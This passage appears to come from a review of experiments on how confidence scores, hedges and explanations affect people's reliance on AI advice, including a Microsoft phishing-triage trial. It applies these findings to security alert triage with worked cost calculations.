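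Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found the same split before chatbots were common. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the model's instead. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

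Without the score, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, with little change between 50% and 80%. The score therefore increased reliance overall, and directed it toward cases where the model was more likely to be right. Final accuracy did not differ significantly, but with only 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain.

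Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score did not help because people and the model found the same cases difficult. Suppose, for example, that a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and its confidence score distinguishes the two. Two people each get 72.5% of cases right on their own. With the score, each accepts the model's answer on the easy cases and uses their own judgment on the hard ones.

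| | Easy cases (half) | Hard cases (half) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Person with the same weak spots, alone | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Person with different weak spots, alone | 65% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Model on easy cases, first person on hard ones | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Model on easy cases, second person on hard ones | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Both people use the score sensibly, but the first would do better by always accepting the model's answer. Zhang's participants were in a similar position to the first person. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level.

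*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites another reason confidence scores may not improve decisions: people can't tell right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

Unlike these participants, an analyst can often open a log that the model didn't read, so a low score can lead to a better decision. A low score can't help much when the log needed to decide the alert was never collected, because then the analyst and the model are both likely to get the alert wrong.

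### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet to check answers. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

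First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their final accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. People who never saw the AI's answers were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than any group that saw them.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The margin is again the difference between the two rates.

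| Answers seen | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no AI) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |
| AI, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| General group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| General group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

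A randomly placed hedge can improve the margin, probably because it makes people check the answer. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Checking tends to overturn wrong answers more often than right ones. These participants also accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges at all, so the hedges may have made them more cautious about unhedged answers too. These breakdowns are exploratory, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

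The study is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better than general ones, though it is often read that way. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. In comparisons within each group, the general hedge had the larger effect on agreement.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, hedging lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would reduce overall accuracy for any model that is right more than about 74% of the time. It could still be worthwhile in triage, where a missed attack does much more harm than an unnecessary check. If 20 of 1,000 alerts judged benign were actually attacks, hedging every verdict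 at the same rates would lead to about 29 more checks of harmless alerts and 1.7 more attacks caught. But analysts would probably learn to ignore a hedge that appeared every time, so the effect might not last.

### How people read words and percentages

Similar phrases can have quite different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure", 68% after "I'm fairly sure" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident". The rate was 96% for "I am certain" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe". All these percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is harder to attribute to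 chance.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies, which found that different populations broadly agree on what most of 52 probability expressions mean. The notable exception was "possible", so analysts may interpret a triage model's verdict of "possibly malicious" quite differently.

Readers may interpret a confidence percentage in different ways, even though it looks more precise than hedged wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. An analyst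 who reads "85%" as "already verified" will check less than one who expects three in 20 such verdicts to be wrong.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a percentage (85% or 30%), some with a high- or low-confidence label, and others with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect was small, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on whether the confidence was expressed in numbers or words.

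Participants trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with labels. But the format may not be the reason, since many readers could take "high confidence" to mean more than 85%. Warren and colleagues measured opinions, so the results don't show whether anyone would have acted on an answer.

### Scores that are ten points off

Most people don't notice when a score is badly calibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three options. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

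| Average confidence shown | Adoption of AI advice | Gain in accuracy over first choice | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | not applicable |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

Shifting average confidence by ten points changed how often people adopted the advice by 13 to 16 points, although the advice was no better or worse. Overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more correct advice. Both reduced the gain in final accuracy by around 40%. Ten points is a modest error for actual models, about the smallest gap that Choi and colleagues found among eight of them.

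The experiment shows that a score can do harm even though the model's answers are equally accurate. It had no group without scores, so it doesn't show that a calibrated score is better than none.

Warning people about the miscalibration did not significantly improve their final accuracy. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognized the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice. For a SOC, this suggests that recalibrating the confidence figure before analysts see it is better than telling them it is too high.

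### More detailed displays

A single score for a whole answer may not show which part is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three uncertainty displays, each with a different level of detail, with no display. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the model's stated percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. A third saw words shaded according to their token probabilities. Everyone could open the links provided or search the web.

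The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers but did not increase their agreement with the AI. The shaded words did increase agreement, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are highly predictable, so most of the text stays unshaded even when the answer is wrong. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less themselves. None of the displays reliably improved final accuracy.

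The researchers did not choose the scores for their quality, and they note that current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. A better-calibrated display might therefore have helped more. The reduced checking is still a concern for triage, because an agent that attaches a confidence figure to every step of its investigation could make analysts less inclined to open the logs.

### Learning from feedback

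People might learn over time how much to rely on a model, but they seem to need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answers relied on the model more or less depending on how good its advice was. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded participants just as often as one that had been right four times in a row. In the final trials without feedback, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when the participants had started out unsure, and 44% of the time when they had started out confident.

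Reliance was high from the start, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment, and showed little sign of growing with experience. It fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people were already very confident in their own answers and feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful.

Zhang's participants also learned the right answer after every prediction, which may have helped them use the score well. Analysts rarely get this feedback on benign verdicts. An analyst who closes an alert for a real attack may learn of the mistake months later or never.

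## Experiments on how written explanations change reliance

By 2020, many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a weakness in that evidence. In all eight studies it reviewed, the AI alone did better than people using its advice. In one, where the task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if they don't notice any of its mistakes.

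Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Around 100 people in each group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews were highlighted words. Those for the LSAT questions were arguments of one or two sentences that a researcher had adapted from an exam-preparation book or, for wrong answers, made up. The experiment measured what an explanation adds to a confidence score, the effect that matters to an analyst who sees both.

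People got 89% of the beer reviews right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without help. They got 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. No explanation improved accuracy significantly on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

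The explanations may have added little because the confidence score already pointed to most of the AI's mistakes. The AI made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, seven of them in the half where its confidence was lowest. People also rarely used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT questions, which took about a minute each, only 2% reported doing so.

### Sources and contradictions

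Language models can write explanations that are much fuller than a set of highlighted words. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web.

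| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The margins are negative because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The paper reports no significant difference between those two increases, so the safest reading is that explanations raised agreement whether or not the answer was right. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and that difference was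 significant.

Sources had this effect although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they left the sources unopened, and 19.5% if there were none. Participants who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Most of their answers in these cases were still wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

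Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources undid much of the benefit. Agreement rose by 6.5 percentage points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Suppose the same changes occurred in a SOC with 1,000 benign verdicts, 20 of them on real attacks, where analysts check every verdict they reject. The explanations would save about 64 checks on harmless alerts and cause 1.7 more missed attacks, or about 37 checks saved per additional miss. They would do more harm than good if the SOC considers a miss as bad as 500 checks, or even 50.

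Contradictions within an explanation seemed to make people more careful. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One affirmed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People still agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers did not place them at random, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons.

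None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, and neither did nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In this small sample, the absence of a contradiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 (1 divided by 9/12) in favor of the answer being right. The ratio may be different for a model that explains its own mistakes, because Kim and colleagues told the model which answer to defend. Software could flag contradictions for analysts, but it would have had nothing to flag in those nine explanations for wrong answers.

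### Neutral and persuasive narratives

If explanations increase reliance through persuasion, more persuasive ones should increase it more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Using a table of facts, half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. Three quarters also read a narrative supporting the prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

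The researchers expected more persuasive narratives to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither happened. People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral narrative than with no narrative. The increase with the persuasive narrative fell just short of significance, and reliance was lower still with the extreme one, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. A sober tone in a triage rationale therefore does not protect against overreliance, since only the neutral narrative clearly raised reliance.

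Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, or between any style and the prediction alone. This result does not prove that the extra reliance was indiscriminate. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and a narrative raises agreement by 5 percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike. With two possible answers, accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. In an exploratory analysis, however, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. That would make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which is more worrying than a general increase in agreement.

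GPT-4o wrote the narratives from the same details that participants saw in the table, so the narratives gave them no new facts about the case. In triage, by contrast, a rationale can include what the agent found in logs that the analyst hasn't opened. Marusich and colleagues also told participants the right answer after every decision, while analysts seldom learn it that soon.

### Do explanations persuade without informing?

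*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* concludes that the usual kinds of explanation are "persuasive but not informative". The study used difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants, 25 in each of five groups, had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

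One group saw only the answer. A second also saw an argument for it, which a different DeepSeek model wrote afterwards, and a third saw arguments for and against. A fourth saw R1's full reasoning, and a fifth saw a summary of it. The last column shows "false trust", the paper's own measure, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Margin (points) | False trust |
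|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people who read it were better at telling the two apart. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For the one-sided argument, the precision and recall figures elsewhere in the paper imply slightly different rates, with acceptance rising from 61% to 75% for right answers and from 53% to 58% for wrong ones.

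The paper also states that explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer alone had the highest false trust. A footnote attributes this to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. That does not explain the difference, because the researchers assigned people to the five groups at random.

The study is too small to establish the opposite conclusion either. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two margins is about 10 points, and somewhat more because each person made several judgments. The one-sided argument's gain of 10 points over the answer alone is about one standard error, and the gain from two-sided arguments is about one and a half. The main text reports no significance tests.

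Participants' ratings fit the paper's claim better. After each problem, they rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they found the one-sided argument helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so an argument that seemed helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. For the full reasoning, the figures were 62 and 51, a ratio of about 1.2. By the earlier calculation, a SOC would need a ratio of about 10 to close alerts because the rationale was convincing.

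The ratings would also mislead a company that chose its display by asking users. People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57%, although the full reasoning had the larger margin. When they found the full reasoning unhelpful, they mostly rejected the answer, and 67% of their judgments were right. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and only 56% of their judgments were right.

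### Arguments for and against

Two-sided arguments had about the same margin as the full reasoning, but people accepted fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, which would suit a SOC. If analysts behaved like these participants, replacing one-sided rationales with two-sided ones would add about 62 checks on harmless alerts per 1,000 benign verdicts and catch 2.2 more of the 20 attacks. That is about 28 extra checks for each additional attack caught, which would be worthwhile even if missing an attack were only as bad as 50 checks.

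Other experiments were less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues also found that people were no more accurate when they saw explanations of the AI's two most likely answers than when they saw an explanation of one. When the second explanation appeared only if the AI's confidence was low, people were less inclined to follow the AI in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and some mistakes occurred where confidence was high. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram of arguments for and against. It did not reliably improve accuracy either, and people who saw it checked less.

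Two-sided arguments may also suit some readers better than others. In the study of exam problems, people who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. People who already knew how to solve it judged 62% correctly with two-sided arguments and 80% with the answer alone. The 62% appears to come from only about 13 judgments, so it's weak evidence that counterarguments confuse knowledgeable readers, but the possibility would be worth testing with experienced analysts.

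The objections also have to be more convincing when the verdict is wrong. A model can always produce an argument against a verdict, and if its arguments sound equally convincing whether the verdict is right or wrong, they will make the analyst more cautious but no better at finding errors. AIDA's built-in critic had the opposite problem, since it found almost nothing to object to in the agent's remaining errors.

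### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depended on the task. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text from the model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected its answer.

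Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Only the last change in confidence was significant, so the explanations made the students surer of their answers without making those answers more accurate.

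In a second experiment with 100 students, the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences in error correction between the groups were just short of statistical significance, and the four groups that had the AI's help did not differ significantly in accuracy.

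The results for LSAT questions were much more favorable to explanations. Eighty students, 20 in each group, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again answered six correctly. Here, an error counts as corrected only if the student also chose the right option.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected the AI's errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
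| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. This is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions, although the 24-point gain came from groups of 20 and would probably shrink in a larger study. The evidence on error correction is less certain than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for both, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

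Cohen and colleagues suggest that the LSAT explanations worked better because the questions are also verbal, whereas a reader must translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The experiments also used different models, so the researchers can't isolate the reason. The probabilities differed too, and on LSAT questions the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would explain why the probabilities helped so little there.

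The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who also found that these explanations did not help on LSAT questions. The way they were written may explain the difference between the two kinds of explanation. A researcher who writes the best case for a wrong answer will hide its flaw, but a model that has made a mistake may write out the faulty step. Consistent with this, R1's own reasoning on the exam problems did not increase acceptance of its wrong answers, while an argument written afterwards by another model may have increased it slightly. If this is right, experiments in which someone deliberately defends wrong answers exaggerate how persuasive a model's mistakes are.

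This hypothesis implies that rationales are more useful for triage when they come before the verdict and lead to it, like those of the model that Khanna and colleagues trained. But it applies only to mistakes that a reader can find in the reasoning, so such rationales would not help with the alert from the laptop on a home network.

### The cost of finding the mistake

A reader may ignore an explanation because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Fok and Weld also use mazes as an example of problems whose answers are easy to verify. In the experiment, an AI chose one of four exits as the correct one and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

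In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the route saves. An easy maze takes little effort to solve, so the route saves little. In a hard maze, tracing the route takes far less effort than solving the maze, so people who would otherwise have accepted the AI's answer checked it.

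The researchers then gave other people the same route as a written list, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained all the information needed to catch the error, but people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. To check the list, they had to follow it through the maze one step at a time. A prose rationale for an alert can have the same weakness. If it mentions a suspicious command somewhere in an hour of activity, the analyst still has to find the log entry. A link to the entry works more like the highlighted route.

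In an exploratory experiment, the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, which made the AI's mistake obvious. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. This result shows that people don't accept wrong advice out of general deference to a machine. Triage software could mark some errors similarly, such as by highlighting a quoted value that doesn't match the log.

People also checked more when being right was worth more to them. A 50-cent bonus for each maze reduced overreliance compared with a one-cent bonus. An analyst has a professional reason to catch attacks but more immediate incentives to clear the queue.

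### Which experiments resemble triage

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision closest to the one an analyst makes. The study asked 208 people to check public claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a certainty percentage. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, rather than judging the claim directly. An analyst similarly chooses between closing an alert and investigating it further. Participants had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click in the same window.

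One group saw only the verdict and percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict. A third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Margin (points) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
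| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out a harmful effect. Each group made about 276 judgments of wrong verdicts, so the 4-point increase in use of wrong verdicts with explanations of the verdict has a margin of error of at least 8 points either way. The data are consistent with an increase as large as the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers.

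However, people who had an explanation were clearly less likely to open all the evidence, probably because the explanation or a single document seemed to be enough. In this experiment, they made about as many good decisions with less reading. In triage, the same habit would be safe only if the skipped evidence agrees with the rationale, and the alerts where it disagrees are the ones that matter most.

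Putting the documents in the same window seems to have encouraged people to read them. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. The tasks also differed, which may explain part of the difference. Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Some also trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, although the researchers had removed all information about its source. Triage rationales contain many such figures, such as the 17 of 95 scanning engines that flagged a domain.

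Reviewing some kinds of alerts resembles the tasks in other experiments. Checking a malicious verdict that rests on one command is like checking a hard maze with the route drawn in, provided the rationale links to the command. When the agent has quoted the right record but misread it, as with the image file it took for an attack, the task is more like an LSAT question, because a careful reader can find the error in the text. If the log that would settle a case doesn't exist, the analyst can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, like the high school graduates judging exam problems.

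The AI in these experiments was wrong on between 16% and 50% of the questions, far more often than in triage. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, but analysts who read 50 sound rationales for each bad one may stop checking them. If so, the experiments would underestimate how often analysts in a SOC accept wrong answers.

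## Experiments on security tasks

Bono's trial most closely resembles the situation of an analyst reading a triage verdict. It involved 167 professional security analysts and real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Microsoft was testing its own product, the Phishing Triage Agent. The agent's benign verdicts were right 95% of the time, far more often than the AI's answers in the experiments with the general public.

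### The Microsoft phishing trial

Microsoft drew 93 reported emails at random, and expert graders found 11 attacks among them. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to see how analysts would respond. The trial used ten false benign verdicts and five false malicious ones. To create a false benign verdict, Bono flipped the agent's verdict on an attack and replaced the justification with one that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an attack posing as a message from Microsoft 365 got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The borrowed text did not obviously conflict with the attack.

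Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the message text and lists of links. Every queue contained five attacks and 20 harmless emails, and the AI agent had misclassified one of each. A control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on the task page and could open a text file with its justification. Their queue began with the five emails that the agent had labelled malicious, which were four attacks and one harmless email. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts or justifications.

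In the trial, the analysts who saw the verdicts learned at the start that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign ones were correct, but they got no confidence figure for individual emails. The two percentages matched their queue exactly, since four of five malicious verdicts and 19 of 20 benign ones were correct.

The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The controls never saw the agent's verdict, so their column shows how often analysts reached the same verdict without its influence.

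| Agent's verdict | Controls | Analysts who saw the agent's output | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 82% | 88% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Benign, right | 65% | 86% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong | 17% | 46% | 29 | 0.001 |

The last row is the most important. Each analyst reviewed one attack that the agent had called benign. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's output missed that attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 controls.

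The agent's output also prevented many false alarms. The controls called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, while the analysts who saw the output called only 14% malicious. But the output did not make analysts better at telling right benign verdicts from wrong ones. The controls agreed with right benign verdicts 48 points more often than with wrong ones, and the other group 40 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For malicious verdicts, the gap was 34 points in both groups. As in many of the experiments with the general public, people who saw the output agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right.

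### Fourteen false alarms for one missed attack

Whether the display is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Take the 20 emails in a queue that the agent called benign, 19 of them harmless and one an attack. At the rates in the table, showing the agent's output leads to 19 × 0.21, or about 4, more harmless emails judged correctly. It also leads to 0.29 more missed attacks. The display therefore does more harm than good if a missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms:

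$$\frac{19 \times 0.21}{1 \times 0.29} \approx 14$$

The break-even point is imprecise because both differences come from just over 100 analysts. Its plausible range, estimated from the p-values, is about 5 to 35.

The number of false alarms avoided per additional miss also rises as attacks become rarer. Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails benign and 20 of them are attacks. At the same rates, the display would lead to about 206 fewer false alarms and 5.8 more missed attacks, or roughly 35 false alarms avoided per additional miss. A SOC that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms would still do better without the display.

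The trial's pay scheme gave misses much less weight than that. Analysts earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, and their bonus depended on how they ranked in points and speed. Calling an email malicious therefore earned more points on average only if the email had more than a 20% chance of being an attack. The analysts knew that the chance was about 5% for an email the agent had called benign, so accepting that verdict was the better choice unless the email itself looked clearly suspicious.

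Some of the 46% may therefore reflect a sensible response to the incentives rather than misplaced trust in the agent. By the checking rule, a SOC that considers a miss as bad as 500 checks would set the threshold at 0.2% rather than 20%. Analysts might miss less in an experiment that rewarded them on that basis, although those working through a real queue are also rewarded for speed.

### Whether analysts should review benign verdicts

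Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent judges benign, because they mostly agree with those verdicts. Microsoft's product already closes these emails without review.

The trial's figures instead support having analysts review the emails that the agent calls benign. Analysts who saw the agent's output still caught 54% of the attacks it had called benign, whereas a SOC that closes those emails unread catches none of them. The paper's table labels review times in seconds, but the figures add up only as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50 minutes, about the total given for the whole queue. At 1.8 minutes each, reviewing 20 benign verdicts takes 36 minutes and catches 0.54 attacks. Each attack caught therefore takes a little over an hour of work and comes with about five false alarms, which few SOCs would consider excessive.

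The conclusion would make more sense for a more accurate agent. If 98% of benign verdicts were right, each attack caught by reading them would take nearly three hours and bring 13 false alarms. At 99.8%, it would take about 28 hours and bring about 130. But Microsoft internally measured the agent's recall (the share of attacks it identifies) at around 80%, so a SOC that leaves benign verdicts unread would close about one attack in five without anyone looking at it.

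Reviewing the malicious verdicts, which Bono recommends keeping, was less useful in the trial. Each queue contained four correct malicious verdicts and one incorrect one. Analysts rejected 12% of the correct verdicts and 46% of the incorrect ones, so their review let through an average of 0.48 real attacks per queue and corrected 0.46 false alarms. This does more harm than good if a missed attack is even slightly worse than a false alarm. The analysts came from outside Microsoft and could not contact the sender or look up the company's suppliers, so a SOC's own staff might do better with both kinds of verdict.

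A third option is to have analysts review a sample of the emails that the agent called benign, without seeing its verdicts. The controls in effect did this and caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had called benign. They spent longer on each harmless email (2.4 minutes) and raised about eight false alarms per attack caught instead of five, but they spent slightly less time per attack caught, just under an hour. Reviewing such a sample would also supply the labels needed for recalibration.

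The paper also states that the gains in productivity did not reduce protection. The question posed before the results is whether recall stays within about three percentage points of the manual baseline. With an 80% accurate agent and no review of benign verdicts, recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the controls. Adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated difference was 4 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points either way, so the trial is far too small to establish that recall stayed within three points of the baseline.

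Analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute with the agent, on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it calls benign. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to the skipping and 17% to seeing the verdicts and explanations, so the total gain is weak evidence about the effect of showing them. Only 11 of the 93 emails were attacks, so without skipping, analysts would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

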